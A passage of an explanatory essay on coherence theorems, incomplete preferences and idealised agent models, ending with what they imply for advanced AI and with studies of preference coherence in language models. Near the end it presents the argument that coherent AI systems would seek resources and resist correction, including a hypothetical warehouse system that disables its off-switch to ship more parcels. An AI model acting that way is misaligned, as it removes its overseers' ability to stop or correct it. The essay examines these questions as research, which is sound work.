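She might accept the fourth offer, because she can't rank the apple against an orange minus a cent. If she declines the third offer, she risks paying a cent for an orange she could have had for free, and she can't get anything she prefers to the orange. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is effectively choosing between the apple minus 2 cents and the orange. She can't rank those either, so she might pay the 2 cents. If she declines the first offer, she might lose 2 cents instead of 1, and she can't get anything she prefers to the apple minus 1 cent. So she pays the cent, although she could have kept the apple for free by declining all four offers.

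The pump works only if she ignores the options she has already declined. Gustafsson thinks she should, because an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost. Under Thornley's policy, she takes those options into account. Once she has declined a free orange, she won't pay a cent for one, so she can safely decline everything and keep her apple.

Whether reason permits this is a hard philosophical question. If we only want to predict whether a capable system will lose money, Thornley has the stronger argument. Under his policy, a system with preferential gaps can protect itself by using its past choices to break ties, and it never has to refuse an option it prefers. Someone with circular preferences has no equally good defence. The job candidate with the corrupt dean could also avoid paying by sticking to a plan, but only by refusing a contract that the candidate preferred.

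### Planning for uncertain offers

Wentworth objects that Thornley's agent has to know which trades are coming. When someone offers John and David an anchovy pizza, they don't know whether they will get a chance to swap it for pepperoni.

Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer, the pair can compare keeping mushroom with a lottery between pepperoni and anchovy. They may not be able to rank these, and then either choice is acceptable. But if they keep mushroom and the pepperoni offer would have come, they will have missed out on pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

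One reader argued that the pair should always take the lottery, because its result will be either better than mushroom or unranked against it. Thornley shows that the general rule behind this argument produces a cycle. Suppose a coin toss gives someone an orange minus a penny on heads and an apple plus a penny on tails. Under the rule, a plain orange beats this gamble, because it is better than the result on heads and unranked against the result on tails. The gamble in turn beats a plain apple, because it is unranked on heads and better on tails. By the same reasoning, a plain apple beats a gamble between an apple minus a penny and an orange plus a penny, and that gamble beats a plain orange. The rule therefore ranks the orange above itself, so someone with incomplete preferences has good reason to reject it, even though she will sometimes regret her choices.

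### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen formalised Thornley's idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given the options still open. Among these, it picks any plan that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier step.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule can't be forced into a sure loss, and never accepts one or passes up a sure gain. Instead of transitivity, the proof needs only the weaker condition that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. It covers uncertain events as well as known sequences of offers. The result holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, provided the agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.

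This refutes the general claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that any system which avoids dominated strategies must have a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works for committees that follow the veto rule, but an agent can have incomplete preferences without following that rule.

### Does such an agent come to look complete?

Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent might have incomplete preferences in name only, because it picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. He said the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the process by which an agent's past choices gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences.

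Petersen responds with the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as easily have chosen the hay, and it might do so tomorrow.

We can't tell from a single journey whether the mule has a preferential gap, because some utility function will fit that journey. We could find out by repeating the test, because a mule with a gap may still choose the water half the time after we add a carrot to the hay. So Wentworth is right about what an agent does while it carries out one plan, but coherence depends on what it would do across many separate choices, and Petersen is right about those.

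The agent may also discover options it hadn't thought of when it made its plan, and declining some of these could limit its later choices. Petersen shows that these limits can't fill in all the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as hay of various qualities and water of various qualities, and the agent can rank all the options within a class but can't rank any across classes. At least one option in each class then remains open, however many choices the agent makes.

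Many everyday gaps in preferences don't meet this demanding condition. The person who couldn't rank her job against one with more free time could rank them if the second job paid another $200. John and David can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but they rank sausage above both. Petersen's limit on trammelling therefore applies best to gaps that no improvement could settle.

Thornley also admits that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep those gaps. If it came to prefer oranges to apples, it would choose oranges, which isn't wrong by its present preferences. So unlike a committee with vetoes, it has no motive to complete its preferences, but it has no clear motive to resist completing them either.

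### What a group would have to agree on

Thornley's policy is harder for a group to follow than for one agent. John would have to accept anchovy and trust David to accept pepperoni next, but David would rather stop at anchovy because he prefers it. The pair therefore need a contract to follow the policy.

The contract could be much narrower than the one Wentworth and Lorell propose. David could promise to accept pepperoni whenever John has just given up mushroom for anchovy, and both could otherwise keep their vetoes. If they know that the two offers are coming, this promise is enough to get the sure gain, and they don't have to rank anchovy against pepperoni in any other situation.

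Random offers give the traders a reason to agree on more. Suppose the members of a group share the same beliefs, can randomise, and choose a joint plan that cannot be changed to benefit one member without hurting another. Their plan then maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, by the same geometry that underlies the complete class theorem. For that set of expected offers, the group acts as if it had one utility function.

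But a different set of offers could lead them to a plan with different weights. Efficiency alone doesn't determine the weights, and Soares accepts that the members also need some shared idea of what is fair. To become a coherent agent, they would have to commit to the same weights for every future offer, including offers nobody has thought of yet. Traders in real markets commit to far less, because their contracts cover particular loans, shares and risks.

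## When does an idealised agent model still tell us something true?

People leave some options unranked, markets respond differently when wealth changes hands, and groups of traders rarely sign the contracts that would make them act as one agent. So, strictly speaking, the coherence theorems probably don't apply to any real person or market.

In a well-known joke, a farmer whose cows give too little milk asks a university for help. A team led by a theoretical physicist studies the farm for two weeks, and the physicist reports a solution that works only for spherical cows in a vacuum.

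Critics make the same complaint about the coherence theorems. They argue that the theorems only establish what follows if a system meets certain conditions, so if no real system meets them, we can't learn anything about real systems from the theorems.

This is logically correct, but it would also rule out much of physics. Newton proved that a uniform sphere attracts things outside it as if all its mass were at its centre. The Earth, however, is about 0.3 per cent wider at the equator than from pole to pole. An astronomer predicting the path of Mars can ignore this bulge, but an engineer tracking the International Space Station has to account for it, because it swings the station's orbit round by about 5 degrees a day. So a critic needs to do more than point out that an assumption is false, but anyone who relies on the assumption needs some reason to think that the error has little effect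 on the conclusion.

### Do false assumptions matter if the predictions are good?

In 1953, Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions, arguing that we should judge a theory by its predictions. An expert billiards player doesn't solve equations for the angle and spin of each ball, but we can predict his shots well by assuming that he does, because he wouldn't be an expert if he often missed.

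Good predictions are a reason to trust a model with more predictions of the same kind. But they don't explain why the model works, so we can't tell where it will stop working. Gary Becker's random shoppers buy fewer apples when the price rises, just as coherent shoppers do. An economist who correctly predicts the fall in sales still doesn't know which kind of shopper she is dealing with. She would need to know that to work out how much the price rise hurt them, because random shoppers have no preferences to satisfy.

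Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption:

- a negligibility assumption, that some factor has too little effect to matter;
- a domain assumption, that the theory applies only in certain conditions;
- a heuristic assumption, which simplifies the early steps of an argument.

In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki applies this to an economist who assumes that a country has no foreign trade. The assumption is false of almost every country. But she may mean that trade has too little effect on inflation to spoil her forecast, which is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland. She may mean that her model covers only countries with very little trade. Or she may plan to add trade in a later chapter.

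An economist who leaves trade out of her model may mean that trade is negligible, or that the model covers only some countries. Both are claims about real economies that somebody can check. If she just plans to deal with trade in a later chapter, that is only a fact about her work. Mäki says an assumption can also make the mathematics easier, help students learn, or get a paper into a journal, and none of this is a reason to believe the model. He is surely right, and people who defend the coherence theorems often overlook this.

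### Sorting the assumptions about agents

Three of the assumptions behind coherent agents cause most of the problems: that preferences are complete, that finding the best option takes no time or effort, and that the agent has no internal state. A system has no internal state if its response depends only on the options in front of it, not on something like hunger or, in the pepper and mushroom market, who is rich. Each assumption can belong to any of Musgrave's categories, depending on how we use it.

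| Assumption | Negligible error | Outside the model's domain | If we drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An investor can't rank portfolios worth within a dollar of each other | Choosing between teaching people to read and helping them live longer | A set of utility functions replaces the single one |
| Costless computation | Finding the cheaper of two identical kettles | Chess | The best choice depends on the cost of thinking |
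| No internal state | A market over one minute, while wealth hardly moves | A market over ten years | We need to know the system's history |

A model that assumes unlimited computation is hopeless for chess. Two players who could compute without limit would both know the result of perfect play before the first move, so every game between them would have the same result. Even shoppers don't compare all their options, because a shop with 100 products offers about 10³⁰ different baskets to someone who buys at most one of each.

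John Wentworth once treated completeness as purely heuristic. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, he argues that mathematicians include many conditions only to keep a proof tidy, and that the central idea holds without them. He says that if someone has no utility function over some range of outcomes, other people can exploit her using only those outcomes. He answers the objection that nobody goes around offering us money pumps by arguing that we face trade-offs anyway, and will waste resources if we handle them inconsistently.

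A critic replied in the comments that the relaxed version usually has no proof, unlike the strict theorem, whose proof anyone can look up. The critic was right about completeness. Wentworth's own later model of a committee with vetoes has no utility function, yet nobody can exploit it. Sami Petersen proved that a single agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid sure losses.

Wentworth is more convincing on Dutch books. He is right that most of the theory survives if people buy and sell at different prices. Nau and McCardle's theorem covers this case, although several sets of probabilities may then fit a person's prices. Another reader thought completeness was boilerplate as well, because Robert Aumann's version of the theory omits it and loses only the uniqueness of the utility function. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but uniqueness matters a great deal for predicting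 what the agent will choose.

It can be hard to tell which conditions a theorem needs. Wentworth opens with a theorem that any smooth function that rises with each of its inputs and ignores their order can be turned into addition, as logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Read literally, this is false. The function xy + yz + zx meets all three conditions when its inputs are positive, but it can't be turned into addition. If the third input is 0.5, the function gives 8 when the other two are 1 and 5, and 8.5 when they are 2 and 3. If the third input is 2, the same pairs give 17 and 16, so their order reverses. If the function could be turned into addition, the third input would add the same amount for both pairs and could never reverse their order.

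The full theorem also requires that we can combine the inputs in stages and get the same answer whichever two we combine first. Wentworth left out this condition, which is essential, though he may be right that smoothness is boilerplate.

### Small violations with large effects

For some theorems, but not all, the conclusion nearly holds whenever the conditions nearly hold.

In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond gave a famous example of how the effort of gathering information can affect prices. Suppose many shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $10, and every shopper would pay up to $30 for it. If shoppers can compare prices without effort, the shops undercut one another until the price is $10. Now suppose each shopper sees one shop's price without effort, but checking another shop takes a cent's worth of effort. If every shop charges $10, any of them can add half a cent without losing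 a customer, because no shopper will make a cent's worth of effort to save half a cent. The other shops can then do the same. This reasoning applies at every common price below $30, so none of those prices is stable.

So a cost of one cent changes the predicted price by $20. Real shops don't all charge the most that people would pay, partly because some shoppers compare prices easily or enjoy doing it, and the model predicts lower prices once it includes them. But an economist who measured only the cost of checking a price would have called it negligible and left it out, which is justified only if leaving it out has a negligible effect on the conclusion.

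### The theory of the second best

In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that a system which meets more of the ideal conditions does not always do better. They called this the general theory of second best.

Suppose a polluting factory has no competitors. Its customers value the first few grams of its product at almost $10 per kilogram, and that value falls by $1 for every kilogram they already have. Each kilogram costs $2 to make and does $4 of damage to the neighbours. The best output is 4 kilograms, because customers value anything beyond that at less than its full cost of $6 per kilogram.

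The factory ignores the pollution, but it also restricts its output to keep the price up. Its most profitable output happens to be exactly 4 kilograms, sold at $6 a kilogram. If the government introduces perfect competition and does nothing about pollution, the price falls to $2 and output rises to 8 kilograms. The total value of the output, minus its full cost, falls from $8 to zero. The reform makes the outcome worse even though the market now meets one more of the textbook conditions for efficiency.

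*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes the general problem. If a market violates two or more of the conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might. The paper criticises the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes".

Individuals can have the same problem. Suppose someone is offered a bet with a 40 per cent chance of winning $120 and a 60 per cent chance of losing $100, which loses $12 on average. She wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 50 per cent, but she also counts every loss double, so she values the bet at minus $40 and refuses it. If a course in decision theory teaches her to stop counting losses double, but she still has the probability wrong, she values the bet at $10 and takes it. She then loses $12 on average, even though she is closer to being an ideal agent than she was before the course.

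Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, explains what the theorem does and doesn't prove. Suppose the value V of a situation depends on several quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, and a constraint C limits the combinations we can have, as a 24-hour day limits walking and working. At the ideal point, every pair of quantities satisfies

(∂V/∂xᵢ)/(∂V/∂xⱼ) = (∂C/∂xᵢ)/(∂C/∂xⱼ).

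In words, the rate at which we are willing to swap one quantity for the other equals the rate at which the constraint lets us. If something prevents this equality for one pair, the best we can achieve generally breaks it for the other pairs too. The exception is when V and C are both separable, meaning roughly that the quantities don't affect one another's contribution to V or C.

The theorem is therefore about rates of exchange between things that interact. Schwarz argues that it is still best to get as close to the ideal as we can, provided we measure closeness only by things that are good in themselves, whose values simply add up, and of which more is always better. Other measures can mislead us. If you need a seven-metre plank to cross a stream and can't get one, a two-metre plank is better than a six-metre one, because neither is long enough and the shorter one is easier to carry.

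Wiens (2019) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theory's mathematics is not specific to economics and extends to many other subjects. Daoust (2024) applies it to beliefs in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* and finds that second-best problems can arise even for people who reason with probabilities.

### Is it worth becoming less incoherent?

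The philosopher Julia Staffel thinks that getting closer to coherence is usually beneficial, at least for beliefs. *Settling the Unsettled* describes her distinction between two kinds of goods. Some, like a dream job, are winner-take-all, so the runner-up gets nothing. With others, every step towards the ideal brings some benefit. If coherence were like the dream job, people who can never be fully coherent would have no reason to try.

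*Unsettled Thoughts* (Staffel 2019) argues that becoming more coherent brings benefits even to someone who never becomes fully coherent. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a series of less incoherent ones that are more accurate whatever happens and less open to Dutch books. We can check this for the person who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. A common measure of error squares the gap between each probability and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and adds up the results.

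| Rain | No rain | Error, whatever the weather | Sure loss per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 10 cents |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 5 cents |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | none |

She gains at every step, but only because she moves in the right direction. She could also become coherent by leaving her probability of rain at 0.6 and lowering her probability of no rain to 0.4. Her error would then fall to 0.32 if it rained, but rise to 0.72 if it stayed dry.

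Staffel's result doesn't guarantee that the more coherent person will do better at every bet. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60 per cent, and she is offered only one bet, a rain ticket for 55 cents. With her original beliefs she buys it and gains 5 cents on average, but after moving to 0.5 and 0.5 she turns it down. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek examines how well such improvements prepare beliefs to guide action, and argues that Staffel's approach needs a small adjustment.

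Staffel's proof is compatible with the theory of the second best. She proves that a person can always improve their beliefs as a whole in two specific ways, while according to the theory, fixing one fault can expose another. Reducing incoherence is a sensible default unless we know that it is offsetting another fault. In a 2021 interview for the University of Colorado Boulder article *Philosopher explores what it means to be imperfectly rational*, Staffel said that psychological experiments can help researchers modify ideal models and ask whether a particular error is bad or trivial.

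### Is expected utility like Newton's theory of gravity?

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) republished arguments that advanced AI systems would resist correction. The researcher Jan Kulveit commented that expected utility was a "dead-end" foundation for such arguments. Another reader compared this to finding holes in Newton's theory of gravity and then rejecting whichever of its predictions you dislike. This reader said that expected utility is the best theory of rational agents we have, and that game theory and much of economics depend on it.

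The comparison with Newton's theory makes expected utility look better than it is. Newton's theory is extremely accurate in everyday life, and we can use relativity to calculate how large its errors are elsewhere. At a tenth of the speed of light, for example, Newton's formula for momentum gives a value about half a per cent too low. Nobody has a similar way to calculate the errors of expected utility. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, changing the amounts and odds reversed the direction in which most inconsistent people violated expected utility, and no leading theory explains all the results.

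Kulveit proposed a different comparison, to a physical theory that was right over only part of its range. Before quantum mechanics, physicists' theory of the light from hot objects worked well for long wavelengths but predicted infinite energy at short ones.

He asks why animals are so unlike expected-utility maximisers when evolution has been improving agents for so long. Part of his answer is that a perfect maximiser would need an impossible amount of computing, which the theory leaves out. But he guesses that two other faults matter most for whether AI systems would accept correction. The theory deals badly with the way agents are made of parts and belong to larger wholes, and it doesn't handle preferences that agents have about their own thinking, as opposed to what happens in the world.

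Other readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disputed whether expected utility predicts anything. One asked for three examples. Another said it is only a framework, so an agent that breaks the axioms is no evidence against it. Both points have some force against the axioms alone, but once an economist specifies the outcomes, the theory can fail a test. Mehra and Prescott's single-household model predicted far too small a reward for holding shares, and supermarket shoppers can fail GARP. The theory's defenders also said that nobody has a better one, which would be a good reason to keep working with it but not to trust it in a new situation.

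### Models that include the cost of thinking

Researchers have already built models that charge agents for computation. In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out an approach called resource-rational analysis. They assume that people use whichever way of thinking gives the highest value of

(expected utility of the resulting choice) − (expected cost of the time and effort).

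A researcher first works out what problem people face, which mental steps they can take, and how much time and effort each step requires. She then calculates the best procedure and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, she revises her account of the mind's limits and tries again.

For example, suppose someone prices a bet by starting from the prize, which is $16 too high, and adjusting down. Each second of thought halves her error. Every dollar of error costs her a dollar, and a second of her time is worth $1.50. The first three seconds save her $8, $4 and $2. A fourth would save only $1, so she stops at a price that is $2 too high. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people reverse their preferences because they start from the prize and adjust too little. In this example, adjusting too little is the best she can do, given the value of her time.

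The model also predicts that she will think for longer when more is at stake. If each dollar of error cost her $3, the fourth second of thought would be worth taking. This prediction counts against the model as an explanation of preference reversals, because Grether and Plott found that the effect was no weaker when people played for real money, although the prizes were modest.

The approach can also become too flexible. If a researcher can assume that thinking takes whatever time and effort she likes, she can make almost any mistake look optimal, much as we can make any system a maximiser by treating whole histories of the universe as outcomes. She needs to measure the time and effort separately, for instance by timing people.

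Kulveit's suggested improvement is information-theoretic bounded rationality, which Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun set out in 2013. It charges an agent for departing from habit. Write p₀(a) for the probability that she would take action a without thinking, p(a) for the probability that she takes it after thinking, and U(a) for its utility. She chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β)·Σ p(a)·ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

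The second sum measures how far she has moved from her habits, and β is higher when thinking is cheaper. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a)·e^(βU(a)) / Σ p₀(b)·e^(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b that she could take. If β is zero she follows habit, and as β grows she becomes an ordinary maximiser.

Suppose her habit is to go to one café 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time. She gets $3 of enjoyment from the first and $5 from the second. If β is 1, she goes to the better café 45 per cent of the time. She gets $3.90 of enjoyment on average and uses about 41 cents' worth of effort, which leaves $3.49. Following habit would leave her with $3.20. Always going to the better café would take $2.30 worth of effort and leave $2.70.

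This model makes testable predictions. Doubling the value of both cafés has the same effect as doubling β, and she would choose the better one 86 per cent of the time. If her habits were reversed, she would choose it about 99 per cent of the time at the original values. So two people with identical tastes can behave very differently, and an observer who ignored their habits would misjudge their tastes.

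Much of the original theory remains, since the agent still has a fixed utility function and chooses better options more often when the stakes are higher. Kulveit himself calls the model quite similar to expected utility and doubts that it is the final answer. It accounts for limited computation, but not for composition or preferences about thinking.

### What a better theorem would have to cover

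In a review of Yudkowsky's essay on coherence, Wentworth wrote that the "real" coherence theorem probably hasn't been discovered yet, and listed what it would need to do.

It would have to cover systems with internal state, and would probably show that they are equivalent to markets of coherent agents rather than to a single agent. He later came to think that contracts could turn such a market into one agent, but the requirement is still reasonable for markets without those contracts.

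A better theorem would also allow for private information. Suppose a bookmaker buys a rain ticket for 60 cents in the morning, sees a new forecast, and sells the ticket for 40 cents in the afternoon. If the forecast was as likely to raise the price as to lower it, she did nothing foolish and nobody could have planned to exploit her. But anyone who didn't know about the forecast would think she had wasted 20 cents.

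Wentworth also wants the theorem to explain how agents should change their beliefs. The bookmaker might sell a rain ticket that she refunds if the morning is clear. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of clouds and a 30 per cent chance of clouds followed by rain, coherence requires her to charge 60 cents for it. But this fixes only the price she charges now, and doesn't show that she must think rain 60 per cent likely once she sees clouds. There are Dutch book arguments for that too, but they assume a bettor who knows in advance how the bookmaker will change her mind.

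Finally, the existing theorems assume that there are resources, such as money, that an agent can waste. Wentworth would like to derive their existence instead. He guesses that an agent makes decisions in many loosely connected areas of life, and that resources are the little information about one area that the agent needs when deciding in another. For example, a family planning a holiday needs to know how much money it has left, but not what it ate last month.

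Wentworth defends expected utility in the meantime by pointing out that many different theorems and some empirical results support it. The theorems aren't independent, though, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume completeness, as does Savage, and the complete class theorem assumes a score for every action in every state. Their agreement therefore doesn't support expected utility if completeness fails.

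### A test for idealised models

Before relying on an idealised agent model, we can identify the false assumption, measure how far it is from the truth in the case we care about, and check whether the conclusion still holds when the assumption is off by that much.

Suppose an economist forecasts the price of peppers in Alice and Bob's market by treating the pair as one consumer. She falsely assumes that the price doesn't depend on which of them has the money. When they are equally rich, a pepper costs one mushroom. If Alice's share of the wealth rises to 52 per cent, the price rises by about 3 per cent, and the economist's error stays below 5 per cent until Alice's share reaches almost 54 per cent. If Alice's share has rarely moved by more than two percentage points a year, the model is good enough for next year's forecast.

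But the same model can't show that the market has a fixed utility function over its total peppers and mushrooms. Even a tiny shift in wealth can make the market reverse a swap it would have made before, which rules out such a function.

When nobody can measure how badly an assumption fails, we can still relax it and see what changes, as economists do when they add foreign trade to a model without it. Petersen relaxed the completeness assumption and found that the agent still avoids sure losses but no longer needs a single utility function.

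## What does the mismatch mean for predictions about advanced AI?

Much of the argument over whether people and markets are coherent agents began as an argument about AI. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to be coherent agents, and think this would make them dangerous. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy.
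2. Highly capable systems don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So highly capable AI systems will maximise expected utility.
4. Such systems will usually seek money, computing power and other resources, and will resist attempts to correct them or switch them off.

The evidence on people and markets bears mainly on the claim that capable systems avoid dominated strategies. Professional traders are skilled, well paid and competitive, yet price gaps persist for years and some mutually beneficial contracts go unsigned. This shows that expertise and competition aren't always enough to prevent waste, though it doesn't prove that a future AI system would be equally wasteful.

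Markets are less useful as evidence against the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. A market whose members can veto trades has no utility function over its total goods, but it also passes up sure gains, so it fits the claim. Sami Petersen's proof that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies does provide a counterexample. Price data also cannot show whether a coherent AI system would let anyone switch it off.

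### Are there any coherence theorems?

Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first step. He says there are no coherence theorems, which he defines as theorems stating that a system is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The theorems people usually cite don't involve losses, apply only to beliefs, or assume that the agent can rank its options.

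Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that an agent without circular preferences must be able to rank everything. Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity don't solve the problem, because they all assume completeness. They work only if the disputed pump for completeness does.

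Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem". He uses the term for any proof that an agent which follows certain principles must have a certain property, so he counts many such theorems. He compared Thornley's claim to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting just because the famous ones don't cover voting systems that use lotteries. Thornley replied that people can use the label however they like, but the argument about AI needs a theorem of the kind he described. Thornley is right about what the argument needs, so defining the term more broadly doesn't fix it.

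Habryka also made the more practical objection that an extremely powerful AI system might violate the axioms only in some trivial situation that never arises. Strictly speaking, no utility function would describe such a system, but that shouldn't reassure anyone. He asked Thornley for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for something similar. He said what matters is whether a system follows dominated strategies, not whether a utility function can represent it. If having no preferences is enough to escape the complete class theorem, then a rock escapes it too, so he wanted an example of something that powerfully steers the future, isn't dominated and doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. He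 offered instead an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but can't rank either against B. Petersen's proof covers such an agent, but nobody has yet pointed to a powerful system that works this way.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought Thornley had attacked a weak version of the case. In her view, AI safety researchers are interested in goal-directed systems from the outset, expected utility has proved a fruitful way to study them, and the theorems are only part of the evidence. Thornley accepted most of this, but pointed out that the version he attacked had been prominent for years. Kosoy's defence gives researchers a good reason to use expected utility, but much less reason to predict that an AI system with preferential gaps would lose them as it became more capable.

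### From coherence to danger

Even if an AI system did maximise expected utility, its behaviour would depend on what it valued. Suppose such a system runs a warehouse, cares only about how many parcels it ships today, and expects the staff to switch it off at noon. It would ship 400 parcels if it let them, or 900 if it took the time to disable the switch, so it would disable the switch. A system that cared more about obeying the staff than about any number of parcels would be just as coherent, but would leave the switch alone.

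Incomplete preferences interest people who want AI systems to accept shutdown, because a system with a preferential gap between stopping at noon and running all day has no reason to give anything up to influence which happens. Exact indifference is more fragile, since adding a single parcel to one option would give the system a reason to interfere.

Preferential gaps do less to prevent a system from seeking resources. The person who couldn't rank her job against one with more time off would still want higher pay for the same hours. An AI system with similar gaps could still want more money or computing power if these helped it by every standard it used. So the prediction that advanced systems will seek resources could be true even if the coherence argument for it fails.

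### Would abler systems find the gains?

Nate Soares thinks markets are a poor guide to advanced AI because they miss sure gains. He expects that if an outsider can easily see a gain, traders who are equally clever and determined to get richer will find some way to collect it. He expects the same of AI systems powerful enough to matter.

John Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus will never make side deals over the body's energy, even if both might gain. Soares agreed, but said that pancreases also aren't a threat to humanity.

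Wentworth's better argument is that anyone who wants an AI system to serve human values first has to work out what people value, which requires a theory of how people behave. Suppose an assistant sees someone refuse to sell a mug for $5 and then, after the mug breaks, refuse to buy an identical one for $5. If it models her as a coherent shopper with fixed tastes, it has to conclude that a mug is worth exactly $5 to her. If she wanted $7 to sell and would pay only $3 to buy, that estimate is a poor guide to either price. Making the assistant more intelligent doesn't solve this problem.

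Soares's forecast is about systems that don't exist yet, but we can already check whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable.

### Coherence and capability in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, giving the options in both orders to allow for models that favour whichever comes first.

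More capable models had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with an expected 25 per cent if a coin toss decided every pair. A single utility function also predicted the larger models' choices better, and their ratings of lotteries came closer to the average of their ratings of the prizes.

This is good evidence of fewer cycles, but much weaker evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more decisive choices as a sign of completeness, but the models had to answer "A" or "B". As in the experiments on people, a forced choice can hide a preferential gap.

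Models might also choose differently if they had to do the task they chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. For example, a model might choose between converting 10 Roman numerals and converting 20, or between two questions from Quora. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, so the earlier result doesn't seem to depend on the choices being hypothetical.

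Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A set about freedom might run from being allowed to leave your village to being allowed to live anywhere. If a model prefers the village version to an unrelated outcome, such as a pet parrot, it should also prefer the better versions to the parrot.

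On average, the models got all seven versions in a consistent order only about 60 per cent of the time. Yet when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. They could therefore identify the better version, but their choices often didn't reflect this when they compared each version with a different outcome.

| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
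|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |

Here, "with reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering. Reasoning improved most models' scores but lowered GLM-4.5's. Size helped less reliably. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60 per cent without reasoning.

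The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model with only a 5 per cent chance of a dip at each of the six steps would fail about a quarter of the time. The test can also be too lenient. A model that always picks the unrelated outcome passes, because its preference for the seven versions never falls. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from one version to the next, which may have raised its score. The table therefore isn't a reliable ranking of the models' coherence, but the frequent failures are hard to dismiss.

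The two sets of results are compatible. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are often far apart in value, so even a model with vague preferences can avoid a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues' neighbouring versions are much closer in value. Better models seem to make fewer glaring contradictions, which partly supports Soares, but finer comparisons don't show the same steady improvement. Newer models are now more capable than all those tested in these experiments.

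### Axioms and roles

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested mostly small models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. But in the tests of independence and continuity, the researchers instructed the models to make as much money as possible, so those tests show whether a model can pursue a given goal and reveal little about whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

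The models' reasoning also didn't always determine their answers. When one small model had to choose between $20 and $30, its reasoning ended with the conclusion that it should answer "indifferent" because it couldn't receive money, but its answer was the $30.

The models were sometimes odd in different ways from people. They named lower prices for selling a mug or an umbrella than for buying one, the reverse of the endowment effect. Most models also strongly preferred an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds. But only red balls paid out, so a coherent agent could make the same choice if it thought the unknown urn held fewer red balls than black. Ellsberg's problem rules out this explanation by asking about a second bet.

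Instructions about mood had a large effect. Models that Tak and colleagues told to act mildly afraid never gambled, whatever the odds. Telling a model to play a professional role may matter too. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early model with no special role passed GARP in 81 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on the type of choice, while 99.9 per cent of random choosers failed. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave similar budgets to a later model, o1-mini. Without a specialist role, its average CCEI was 0.92 in one batch and 0.85 in another. The average was 0.30 when it played an economist and 0.13 when it played a biotechnology expert.

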